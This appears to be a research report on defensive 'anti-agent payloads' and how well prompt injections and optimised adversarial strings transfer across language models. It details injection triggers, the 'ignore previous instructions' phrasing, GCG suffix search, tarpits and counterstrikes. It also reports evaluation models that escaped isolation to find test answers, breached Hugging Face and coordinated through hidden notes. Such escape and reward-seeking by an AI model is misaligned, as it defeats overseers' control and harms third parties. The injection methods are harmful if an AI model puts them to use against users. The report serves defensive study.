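# Do payloads that derail AI agents transfer across models and survive adversarial training?

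## What anti-agent payloads are and why an attacker's agent reads them

An anti-agent payload is text that a defender plants in a computer system for an attacker's AI agent to read. The defender intends it to stop the agent, slow it down, send it after the wrong target or reveal the agent's presence. These agents are language models with tools. An attacker gives the model a goal and some initial access, and the model issues commands, reads the output and works through the target with little human help. Anti-agent payloads draw on the decoys that security teams leave for human intruders and on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read.

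Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes a test of one such payload. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, built an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources, made it look like a corporate production system and seeded it with misconfigurations. It gave an agent a low-privileged user's access keys and told it to act as a red teamer (a tester who plays the attacker), explore the whole account and do as much as it could without destroying anything. The agent, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek 4 Pro, listed the 21 entries in the account's secret store and requested the value of one of them. That entry was a decoy that no legitimate program used. Its value was what Tracebit calls a context bomb, a short text on a subject likely to trip the model's safety mechanisms. DeepSeek then returned an error about risky content instead of the agent's next step. The run ended, and Tracebit received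 an alert that someone had read the decoy.

The attacker's agent fetched the text itself during its normal search for passwords, so Tracebit did not have to break into the attacker's machine.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, the attacker connects it to a harness, which is software that lets the model use tools. The harness first sends the model a goal and a description of the tools. The model plans and writes a command. The harness runs the command on the target, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which reads it and plans again. An intrusion may take hundreds or thousands of these turns.

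The context *c* is all the text the model receives at a given step. The model M produces an action *a* from *c*, the target system E returns an output *o*, and the harness sets the next context to *c* + *a* + *o*. The attacker chooses M and writes the opening text. The defender never sees *c* and does not control M, but E is the defender's own system, so the defender can write part of *o*. The model reads this planted text along with the attacker's instructions, and rereads it at every later step until the harness trims or summarises the conversation.

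An attacker can try to clean the output before the model sees it, but the agent still needs that output to decide what to do next. Real agents also read widely. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), an agent spent two weeks in October and November 2026 trying and failing to break into the AI company Perplexity, and sent about 48,000 requests in one 13-minute burst. It tried 28,000 guessed addresses in the company's API and made 3,681 lookups in cloud storage for the kinds of files that hold credentials. If a defender had left a fake credentials file in one of those places, there is a fair chance the agent would have been seen opening it.

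### Injection with the roles reversed

In an indirect prompt injection, a model follows an instruction hidden in data it reads, such as a web page or a file. Usually the model is working for an innocent person. For example, a stranger hides an instruction in an email, the victim asks an AI assistant to summarise the inbox, and the assistant reads the instruction and forwards private messages to the stranger. This can work because instructions and data reach the model in one stream of text. Chat formats mark which words came from the user and which from a tool, but those marks are part of the same stream, and how much weight the model gives them depends on its training.

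Criminals have also aimed such text at defenders. Tracebit credits two earlier cases for its own idea. In 2025, the security firm Check Point reported malware that carried a message stating, to any AI tool that inspected it, that the file was harmless. Another firm, Socket, found malicious software packages containing strings meant to make an AI analyst refuse to continue.

An anti-agent payload reverses the usual roles in prompt injection. The agent works for the intruder, and the system's owner plants the text. Unlike an ordinary injector, the defender needs no access to anyone else's data, can plant as many copies as seem useful, and can put them where an intruder looks but a legitimate user rarely does. The defender's own AI tools may still come across them. Tracebit's answer is that a malicious agent tends to list and read every secret, while an agent fixing a fault reads the particular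 one it needs. The disadvantage is that the defender has to write the text before knowing which model, harness and instructions the attacker will use, whereas someone attacking a well-known email assistant can open an account and test against the same product.

Because the roles are reversed, attackers benefit when developers make their models more resistant to injected instructions. Training that keeps an assistant from obeying a stranger's email will also tend to keep an attacking agent from obeying a planted file, since the model can't reliably distinguish a criminal operator from a criminal who planted the text.

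Payloads fall into four kinds, according to the weakness each exploits. Embedded commands tell the agent, for example, to quit or connect to a machine chosen by the defender, and they work if the model follows them. Mantis, a research system that answers intruders from fake services, relies on these commands. Odd character strings, which may look like gibberish to a person, cause faulty output by exploiting how a model processes particular sequences of characters. Refusal triggers mention forbidden or unauthorised activity so that the model, or its provider's filter, stops the run. False information, such as a fake password or a service that leads nowhere, wastes the agent's time or exposes the agent if it treats the information as real.

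Embedded commands are indirect prompt injection in the strict sense. False information doesn't have to contain an instruction, so it could still fool a model that had learned to ignore every instruction in its data. There is no reason to expect the four kinds of payload to work equally well on a new model.

### Intrusions run by AI agents

Until late 2025, all this was largely confined to the laboratory. That November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that used the company's own model, Claude. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations and that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself. The group got Claude to do this by presenting the work as defensive tests for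 a security firm.

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, bears more directly on payloads. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines, after which the intruder gathered cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. From the more than 17,000 events in the attacker's log, Hugging Face could tell that it faced an autonomous agent framework. It could not tell which model the framework used, but suggested either a jailbroken hosted model (one prompted into ignoring its safety rules) or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

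Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that models under evaluation for hacking ability had escaped their isolation and gone looking for the answers to their test. No attacker had ordered the breach. An unreleased research model did most of it, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders outside OpenAI could not have tested a payload on the unreleased model beforehand. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that the evaluations ran without the filters that normally screen dangerous cyber activity in its products, so a refusal trigger that depended on those filters would not have worked.

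The same incident offers some unplanned evidence that text an agent finds in its environment, the channel payloads use, can change what the agent does. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left one another notes on an internal package server, first as files and later in directory names. Agents that found the notes changed what they were doing, and OpenAI lists the adoption of other agents' goals among the causes of the breach. One agent that was preparing to copy out a dataset posted a request for the others to hold, and an agent that read it reasoned that it should respect the hold and wait for permission. Another message complained that agents had ignored requests to pause. So a note did make an AI agent wait in the middle of an intrusion, though such notes didn't work reliably. These notes also came from agents with the same goal, which often had useful information to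 share, and agents might be less willing to follow a note from the owner of the system under attack.

Hugging Face's staff also ran into refusals when they fed the attack logs to commercial models for analysis. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. Dangerous-looking text can evidently stop a hosted model even when the user only wants it analysed. But an attacker whose model refuses can switch to another and carry on as easily as Hugging Face did.

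Deliberate attacks of this sort followed within months. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) summarizes the main finding of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. The group's analysts believe that an intrusion campaign ran from start to finish without a human. The system behind it chained several agents together and used both frontier and locally hosted models, so a payload that halted one model might leave the others running. The same month, The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reported Switzerland's first five attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded.

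A defender who recognises the attacker's software still can't be sure which model it runs. The agent that attacked Perplexity used CAIRN, an open-source harness that Google had also seen in attacks on an American aerospace organisation and on targets in Asia. The agent's operator was trying to steal cloud credentials that would give access to two of the newest frontier models. If the theft had succeeded, the operator could have run the same harness with a different model the next day.

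OpenAI itself recommended deception in its response to the Hugging Face breach. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Michael Dalton of OpenAI predicted that attackers would soon deliberately deploy groups of cooperating agents (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Cox (2026), in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, quotes the talk as advising defenders to invest in slowing such agents down, for example with decoy credentials. An agent that cannot tell whether a password is real or will raise an alarm must proceed more carefully, and "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker". Cox writes for Tracebit, which sells deception products, as does CounterCraft, which repeats the remark, so both companies had reason to give it prominence. OpenAI's technical report only lists "deception-based tripwires" among several new ways of detecting trouble in the company's research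 systems. The advice in both the talk and the report covers decoys and the uncertainty they create, but not embedded commands or refusal triggers, which need separate evidence.

### Two questions and how to measure the answers

A defender considering planting a payload first needs to know whether it works on models it hasn't been tested on. Cox could not say whether Tracebit's context bombs would have worked in the attack on Hugging Face, because he did not know which models or framework the attacker had used. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that the technique works only against agents with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run local models without them.

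It also matters whether a payload keeps working, because a decoy may sit in a system for years while new models replace old ones. Companies that sell AI assistants have a strong commercial reason to stop them from obeying strangers' emails and web pages, so they use injection hardening, which trains a model to ignore instructions that arrive in data. As a result, text that stops today's agents may not work on next year's.

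Researchers measure carrying over by the transfer rate. Of the payloads that work on a source model A, it is the share that also work on a target model B:

transfer rate from A to B = (payloads that work on both A and B) ÷ (payloads that work on A)

Suppose a defender tries 100 payloads, of which 40 work on model A, 12 work on model B and 10 work on both. The transfer rate from A to B is 10 in 40, or 25%, while the rate from B to A is 10 in 12, or 83%, so a transfer rate means little without its direction. It also needs to be compared with a baseline. Here 12% of all the payloads work on B, so picking those that work on A roughly doubles the chance of success on B. If 25 of the 100 had worked on B, with 10 still working on both, the payloads that work on A would have been no more likely than the rest to work on B. Models also choose their words partly at random, so a payload can succeed in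 one run and fail in the next. A researcher who counts a payload as working after one success in five runs will get a different transfer rate from one who requires five successes.

The literature's most common measure, "attack success rate", has two opposite meanings. In papers on prompt injection, the attack is the injected text, so a high rate means the text had its intended effect. In papers on defensive payloads, the attack is the intrusion, and a high rate means the agent reached its goal despite the payload. Calling the first "payload success rate" and the second "attacker success rate" avoids the confusion.

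The payload success rate and the attacker success rate don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose a payload halts 80 of 100 agents, 10 of them after they have reached their goal, and 8 of the other 20 agents also reach it. The payload success rate is 80% and the attacker success rate is 18%. The 82 agents that failed include some that would have failed without a payload, so the attacker success rate has to be compared with the rate in runs without one. Tracebit made this comparison in 152 runs on five models. Agents gained full control of the account in 57% of the runs without a payload and 5% of the runs with one. Because 43% of the runs without a payload also fell short of full control, the payload can account for at most the drop from 57% to 5%.

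## Embedded commands and how far they carry between models

Models differ in how readily they follow commands they find in data, so a defender needs wording that works on most of them. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, which was built for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's model, the attacker's goal, or where the defended machine's real weakness is. Newer models have replaced the ones used in the experiments two years ago, but the design shows what a command for an unknown model can look like.

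### Mantis

Mantis runs next to a machine's real services and adds decoys that look easy to break into. Pasquini and colleagues mainly tested two decoys, a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a web login page with a deliberate database flaw. When a visitor exploits the weakness, the decoy alerts a component called the injection manager, which puts a payload into the decoy's next reply. Mantis hides this text from a person using an ordinary terminal or browser, but an agent reads it in the raw output.

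Waiting for the break-in means the payload mostly reaches intruders, because someone who exploits a fake service is probably not a legitimate user. Another reason to wait is that Pasquini and colleagues found agents easier to steer once they had made some progress towards their goal.

The payload has two parts: target instructions, which tell the agent what to do, and an execution trigger, a phrase that gets the model to act on them. A trigger can be optimised for a particular model, but not by a defender who doesn't know which model the intruder is using, so Mantis picks at random from a pool of short, hand-written triggers in plain English. These triggers tell the agent that it has almost succeeded and present the target instructions as the last step. In the Mantis trials, this worked better than the traditional opening, which tells a model to ignore its previous instructions. Because the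 step appears to serve the agent's goal of breaking in, the agent has a reason to take it regardless of its training about obeying strangers.

Mantis can be used for a counterstrike or a tarpit. In a counterstrike, the target instructions lead the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. The simplest version was unreliable because models tended to recognise the command as malicious, and the paper acknowledges that hacking back also raises legal and ethical problems. The tarpit is a fake file system whose folders never end. Mantis repeats its encouragement each time the agent lists a folder, and no agent turned back in the paper's tests.

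For the main experiments, three open-source attacking agents (PentestGPTAuto, AutoPenAgent and HackingBuddyGPT) tried to capture a secret file from three practice machines that their provider rates "very easy". The first two agents ran on GPT-4o and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and HackingBuddyGPT ran on GPT-4o only. Each setup ran ten times, with a limit of 30 rounds per attack. Without Mantis, the agents captured the file in at least nine of ten runs in most setups and in six of ten in the least successful setup. With Mantis, the payload success rate was about 95% and the attacker success rate fell below 3%. A run counted for the defender only if the agent both failed to get the file and did what the payload was designed to make it do.

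An appendix reports further tests on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both with PentestGPTAuto. The totals from its table are 87 successes in 90 runs for GPT-4 and 78 in 90 for Haiku. Haiku's lowest count was for the web page, where the payload succeeded in 24 of 30 runs and the agent took 12 to 15 rounds instead of the usual five or six. In the main experiments, payloads most often failed because the agent botched its attack on the decoy and moved on to another service, so it never received the payload. If the same thing happened with Haiku, the payload succeeded less often because Haiku was worse at hacking, not because it resisted the command.

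The 95% figure comes from four models from two companies, and two of the four were tested in only one agent. The paper also doesn't separate the models used to choose the wording from those used to test it. It shows that one style of command worked in every setup tested, which is encouraging, but it doesn't measure transfer to an unseen model.

### Transfer in the TRAP benchmark

The larger transfer studies test ordinary prompt injection against agents that carry out tasks for a user. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, used working copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They gave agents 18 everyday tasks and planted text on the pages urging the agent to click a button or link. Each of the 35 texts combined a technique for persuading people, such as appealing to authority, with a known method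 of manipulating models. This gave 630 pairs of task and text, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked.

All six models faced the same 630 pairs, so the transfer rates and the baselines come from the same set. The 80 injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models at an average rate of 82.5% (ranging from 74% to 90%), compared with 39.1% for the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The table lists the models from fewest successful injections to most. The averages for the middle four models are calculated from the paper's transfer matrix.

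| Model | Payload success rate | Ordinary tasks completed, with no injection | Average transfer rate to the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 89% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 22% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 83% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 61% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 61% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 67% | 39.1% |

Korgul and colleagues conclude that injections transfer more widely when they succeed on more robust models, so an adversary can develop them on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. The order in the table fits this conclusion, but Llama 4 Maverick complicates it. It completed only 22% of its tasks without any attack, so its low payload success rate may be due more to general incompetence than to good defences. Yet the injections that worked on it transferred more widely than those that worked on Claude.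 In this table, a low injection success rate on the source model predicts wide transfer, whatever the reason for the low rate.

### How much of the asymmetry is arithmetic

Suppose a defender tries 100 payloads on two models. Five work on the strong model, 40 work on the weak one, and 4 work on both. The transfer rate from strong to weak is 4 in 5, or 80%. From weak to strong it is 4 in 40, or 10%. Both rates count the same 4 payloads and differ only in the denominator, so the first is eight times the second whatever the size of the overlap. The gap doesn't by itself show that payloads that beat the strong model are especially good at transferring.

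Chance alone would produce the same imbalance. If success on one model had nothing to do with success on the other, 40% of the 5 payloads that work on the strong model, or 2 payloads, would also work on the weak one. The transfer rates would then be 40% and 5%, still eight to one. The overlap is more informative than this ratio. Chance predicts that 2 payloads would work on both models, but 4 do, so the models do share a weakness, and a payload that works on one is twice as likely as an average payload to work on the other.

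TRAP's figures show the same pattern. Of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5, 71 also worked on DeepSeek-R1, a transfer rate of 88.8%. The rate in the other direction is 26%, because 273 injections worked on DeepSeek-R1 and the same 71 worked on both. Chance predicts an overlap of about 35 (80 × 273 ÷ 630), so the real overlap is again about twice that.

Comparing transfer to a single target is more useful for choosing where to test. Of the 630 injections, 128 (20%) worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The rate was 90.0% among those that had worked on GPT-5 but only 39.2% among those that had worked on DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek-R1 rate could not have exceeded 47%, because 273 injections worked on that model and only 128 worked on Claude; 107 worked on both. But a defender who has to plant one payload will care about the odds for that payload, and choosing one that worked on GPT-5 raises them from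 20% to 90%. However, testing on GPT-5 also rules out 56 injections that would have worked on Claude.

It isn't clear how much of the overlap comes from the injections' wording, because each injection appeared in the same place and during the same task for every model, and placement had a large effect. Of the 80 successes on GPT-5, 77 used a button and 3 used a link. On the copy of LinkedIn, injections in a profile's "About" section worked more than half the time on three open-weight models, while injections in a random post worked at most 4% of the time. Some of the injections that "transferred" may have been in spots where any model would have clicked. A defender can also use a good spot, but the same text may not work as well elsewhere.

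### The 2026 competition

TRAP generated its injections from templates, whereas people wrote the ones in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In each of the 41 scenarios, the agent was partway through a task for a user, and the contestant wrote one piece of the data it would read next, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, the injection had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. Of all the attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

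Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest payload success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. The GPT-5 models were also well below the rest. Kimi K2 was at 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable at 8.5%. Contestants could keep trying, though, and after about 12,000 attempts on Opus they had broken it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes on every model kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

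To measure transfer, the organisers picked up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on all 13 models and two more. Models that couldn't process images skipped the scenarios that needed them. Only 44 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5, and these worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 worked on other models 12% to 69% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Sonnet and never on Opus.

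As with TRAP, part of this pattern will be due to arithmetic. Gemini 3 Pro offers a cleaner test because it wasn't in the competition, so nobody had written attacks for it. Of the whole collection, 16% of attacks worked on it, compared with at least 44% of those that had broken Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which get past strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but their experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that some attacks are just better written.

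The organisers also reran attacks on the models they had already broken, and many failed. For the Claude and GPT families, 50% of reruns or slightly more succeeded, about the same as for much weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a payload exploits the same weakness in every model but works in only half of all runs, testing it once on each new model will show a transfer rate of about 50%. So a rate of 44% to 81% may be close to the best that these attacks could have achieved, and a single failure on a new model is weak evidence that the model resists the payload. A defender's payload may also fail against an intruder even if it worked in tests on the same model.

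The results from the 44 attacks also call for caution because each attack moves a rate by more than two percentage points. Contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which the organisers concede may have inflated transfer. About 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity, so many of the attacks probably resemble one another.

The organisers found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from the same contestant, that had succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In these attacks, the contestant told the agent that it was inside a simulation and showed it a fake control panel. A defender doesn't know what an intruder's agent will be doing when it opens a file, so a template that can work across tasks and models with only a few words changed is useful. The organisers searched only successful attacks, so their finding doesn't show how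 often the template failed.

### Wording that carries and wording that doesn't

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) reports the highest and most uniform transfer figures. The injections were pop-ups on web pages that asked the agent to prove it was human, sign in again, allow notifications or add a browser extension. The button led to a page or download the attacker controlled. The researchers refined the pages against agents running on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, with a different defence in place each time. They kept the pages that compromised Qwen in at least two of three runs and tried them unchanged on two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The agent took the harmful step more than 80% of the time in all 42 configurations.

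The 42 configurations are less varied than they sound, because they cover only two target models, each tested with ten defences for one type of agent and eleven for another, and several of the defences made no difference. Even before refinement, the pages compromised an undefended Qwen agent in 89% of runs for one type of agent and 92% for the other. In 16 of the 21 combinations of defence and agent type, at least 169 of the 180 pages passed the test for inclusion, so the selection removed very few. Zhang and colleagues report transfer only for pages that passed, so the results don't show whether success on Qwen improved a page's odds on the other two models. The study is good evidence that some text works on nearly everything, at least among small models, but much weaker evidence on whether a test on one model predicts the result on another.

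Even here, the pop-up that offered a browser extension worked 68% of the time on the screenshot-reading Gemma agent but only 33% of the time on the screenshot-reading Muse agent, which usually pressed a key instead of clicking the button.

Like Mantis's triggers, these pop-ups present the harmful step as a normal part of the job. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports something similar for "skills", the instruction files an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Poisoned skills that gave the harmful step a plausible pretext worked on models other than the one they were refined on, at overall rates of 79% to 97%.

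Blunt commands seem to transfer less well between models. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid text in scientific papers to raise the scores that AI reviewers gave them on a ten-point scale. An order to ignore all previous instructions and write a positive review raised DeepSeek's average score by about 0.7 points but barely changed GPT-5's. A sentence that addressed GPT-5 as a language model and told it what it should recommend raised its score by 0.8 points. Combining the two raised it by only 0.2, perhaps because the blunt order made the other sentence easier to recognize as manipulation.

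The same study had each model refine the hidden text against itself, then tested the results on the other models. DeepSeek mostly produced short, direct orders, which raised its own scores to the maximum but GPT-5's by only 0.15 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured role-play, and its text raised GPT-5's scores by a full point. GPT-5's text transferred best, raising scores by more than two points on both of the other models. Inflating a review is a much milder aim than getting an agent to run a command, and may be easier to achieve. Zhou and colleagues also offer no direct evidence about why GPT-5 resisted the blunt orders, but the pattern agrees with the Mantis results on older models.

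Tuning a payload too closely to one model can make it less effective on others. In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted commands in the descriptions of tools available to coding agents. They simulated five commercial products, all running on Claude 4 Sonnet, and used each product's leaked internal instructions to rewrite the text until it worked. The average success rate reached 87%. When they tested the same text on other models, the average fell to 26% (40% on GPT-5, 21% on Grok-4 and 16% on Gemini 2.5 Pro).

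Transfer depended as much on the harness as on the model. When GPT-5 replaced Claude, the payload for the coding tool Cline still worked 95% of the time. The success rate of the payload for GitHub Copilot fell from 85% to zero, and was no higher than 1% on the other two models. Xie and colleagues attribute this to Copilot putting all its tool descriptions on a single line, which each model interprets differently. A transfer rate measured in one harness may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for the same pair of models in another. Computer-optimised strings of characters transfer even less widely. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), they transferred to other models in the Qwen family but largely failed outside it.

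### From hijacked assistants to attacking agents

Of these studies, only Mantis involved an agent that was trying to break into a system. Such an agent differs from a shopping assistant in ways that could raise or lower the transfer rate.

An attacking agent spends its time running commands and reading output from strangers' machines, so a payload that asks for one more command doesn't stand out. The defender can also guess what the agent wants, since nearly every intruder is after credentials or deeper access. Mantis's triggers use this, and the defender needs to know nothing else about the attack. A small experiment in TRAP suggests that guessing correctly helps a great deal. Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of an injection's wording so that it mentioned the agent's current task, and the average payload success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar site and from 6.7%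 to 16.7% on the food delivery site.

In other respects the defender knows far less than the people in these studies did. The contestants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing, and they knew the exact action they had to produce. Xie and colleagues had the harness's internal instructions. In a version of their experiment with fewer training examples, their average success rate was 70% with those instructions and 20% without them. Of the competition's three agent types, the coding agents were probably the most similar to an attacking agent, because they also run commands. They had the lowest payload success rate, at 2.5%. The organisers think this may be because those scenarios came from real coding sessions and so resembled the models' safety training data more closely.

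A contestant's attack also had only one turn, while an attacking agent may run for hundreds of turns and encounter many copies of a payload. If each copy worked 10% of the time and every encounter were independent, ten copies would have a 65% chance of derailing the agent at least once. The true figure is likely lower, because a model that recognizes the first copy as a trick will probably recognize the second.

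The aim of the payload matters too. Every payload in the competition called for a harmful action, so a model could refuse either because it recognised an injection or because the action was harmful. A defender who only wants the agent to stop is asking for something harmless, and a safety-trained model may even be somewhat inclined to comply. A counterstrike is closer to the competition's scenarios, and Mantis reports that some models balked at openly malicious commands. Concealment is also less of a problem for the defender. A payload that halts an unattended agent succeeds even if the agent's last message describes it in full, though that message will warn the operator before the next attempt. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met the conditions on its final answer in only about half of those, which reduced its rate to 8.5%. Counting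 the harmful action alone, the rate for Opus 4.5 is roughly 2% instead of 0.5%.

The results in TRAP hint that derailing an agent is easier than commanding it. In 639 of the 3,780 runs, the agent encountered the injected text and then used up all 35 steps without finishing. TRAP doesn't count these runs as successes, but they would be useful to a defender who only needs to stop an agent. Some of them would have failed anyway, since several of the models failed more than a third of their tasks with no injection present.

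These studies differ most from a real defence in that they tested transfer with payloads that had already worked. The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 were selected from about 12,000 attempts, and their transfer rates apply only to a defender who has done comparable work. A defender who plants a single plausible but untested command should expect a success rate closer to the per-attempt range of 0.5% to 8.5%. Mantis did far better with hand-written text, but it was tested on older models, and the agent received its payloads just after breaking into something.

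A defender can select payloads, though, by running an attacking agent against their own decoys, on the strongest models they can get, and keeping the payloads that work several times in a row. Both TRAP and the competition suggest that these payloads will also work on many weaker models. That would cover an intruder who runs an older or smaller open-weight model to save money or avoid a provider's filters.

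Attacks transfer less often to stronger models. Attacks from Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5, and even those from GPT-5 and Grok 4 worked on it only 1% to 5% of the time. The whole collection worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on its successor. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), the fixed injections from a 2024 benchmark had a 0.0% success rate against a GPT-5.6 model. Opus 4.5 is now a year old, so a payload that beat it in the competition would need retesting on the models that intruders can use today.

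## Optimised strings and rare tokens

Embedded commands work because a model processes them as language. Odd character strings exploit how the model turns text into numbers, so they can work even if they mean nothing.

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens (common words, parts of words or single characters) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model has learned values for each entry in the vocabulary, and its computation starts from those values. Developers often build their own tokenizers, so two models can receive the same text as quite different token sequences.

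### Building a string for one model

The standard search method is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They designed it to jailbreak chatbots. The search looks for a suffix that, added to a request the model would normally refuse, makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. A defender could aim for a different output, such as a statement that the task is finished. If *x* is the whole input, including the suffix, and *y* is the chosen output of *H* tokens, the search tries to minimise the loss

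L(*x*) = −log p(*y*₁, …, *y*_H | *x*)

where p is the probability that the model produces that output. A probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6 and a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.7, so a lower loss means a more likely output.

The suffix starts as 20 filler tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to replace one token, too many to test at every step. GCG instead uses the model's weights to compute a gradient, which estimates how much each swap would change the loss. It lists the 256 most promising swaps for each position, picks 512 of these 5,120 at random, runs the model on each and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues repeated this 500 times.

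An optimised string is a list of vocabulary entries that pushes one model towards one output. Another model has different weights and often a different vocabulary, so there is no obvious reason for it to react in the same way. The string can even fail on the model it was built for, because converting the tokens to text and back may produce different tokens. The search in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* discarded any candidate that changed in this conversion. The paper also found that the search didn't need gradients. In a test on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, random swaps produced strings that worked about 33% of the time, against 25% for gradient-guided ones. Both searches still chose among the swaps by measuring the loss on Qwen3-4B, so both fitted the string to that model.

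Longer searches can overfit a suffix to the model or request it was optimised on. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar effect when suffixes are reused on different requests to the same model. Suffixes with a high final loss, normally treated as failures, worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for low-loss suffixes.

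### The early claims of wide transfer

GCG became famous because its suffixes seemed to work on almost every model. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tested them on commercial chatbots with 388 harmful requests. At least one of four suffixes worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM-2 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. The best short suffix on its own worked for 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which Zou and colleagues suggest may explain why the GPT models were so vulnerable.

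*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated the experiment on 13 open models and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. The average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 didn't reliably work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or the other way round. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. The resistant models had all gone through preference training, in which developers reward a model for better answers. The suffixes worked much better on models that had only learned to imitate safe answers.

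Later attempts to improve transfer have had mixed results. A suffix that *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimised on Vicuna worked 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models remained low. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on suffixes from three model families, and its new suffixes transferred better than ordinary optimised ones to models outside the training set. However, the closed models in that test were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both long superseded.

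Findings about jailbreaks may also not apply to payloads that derail agents. For *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four models and looked for what the successful ones had in common. They calculated a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests. Suffixes that pushed the activity strongly away from this direction were the most likely to transfer. Safety-trained models may therefore share a weakness that jailbreaks can exploit. A payload meant to make an agent stop or print a particular number can't rely on that weakness, because it has no refusal to suppress.

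### The 2026 test on agents

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026) is closer to the problem defenders face, because its strings had to make an agent take a specific action with its tools. Each injection was a plain command with 15 optimised tokens before it and 15 after. The researchers built some injections for a single task and others, which they call universal, for many. They optimised them all on Qwen3-4B, then tried them unchanged on seven other models.

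| Model | Success rate, single-task strings | Success rate, universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
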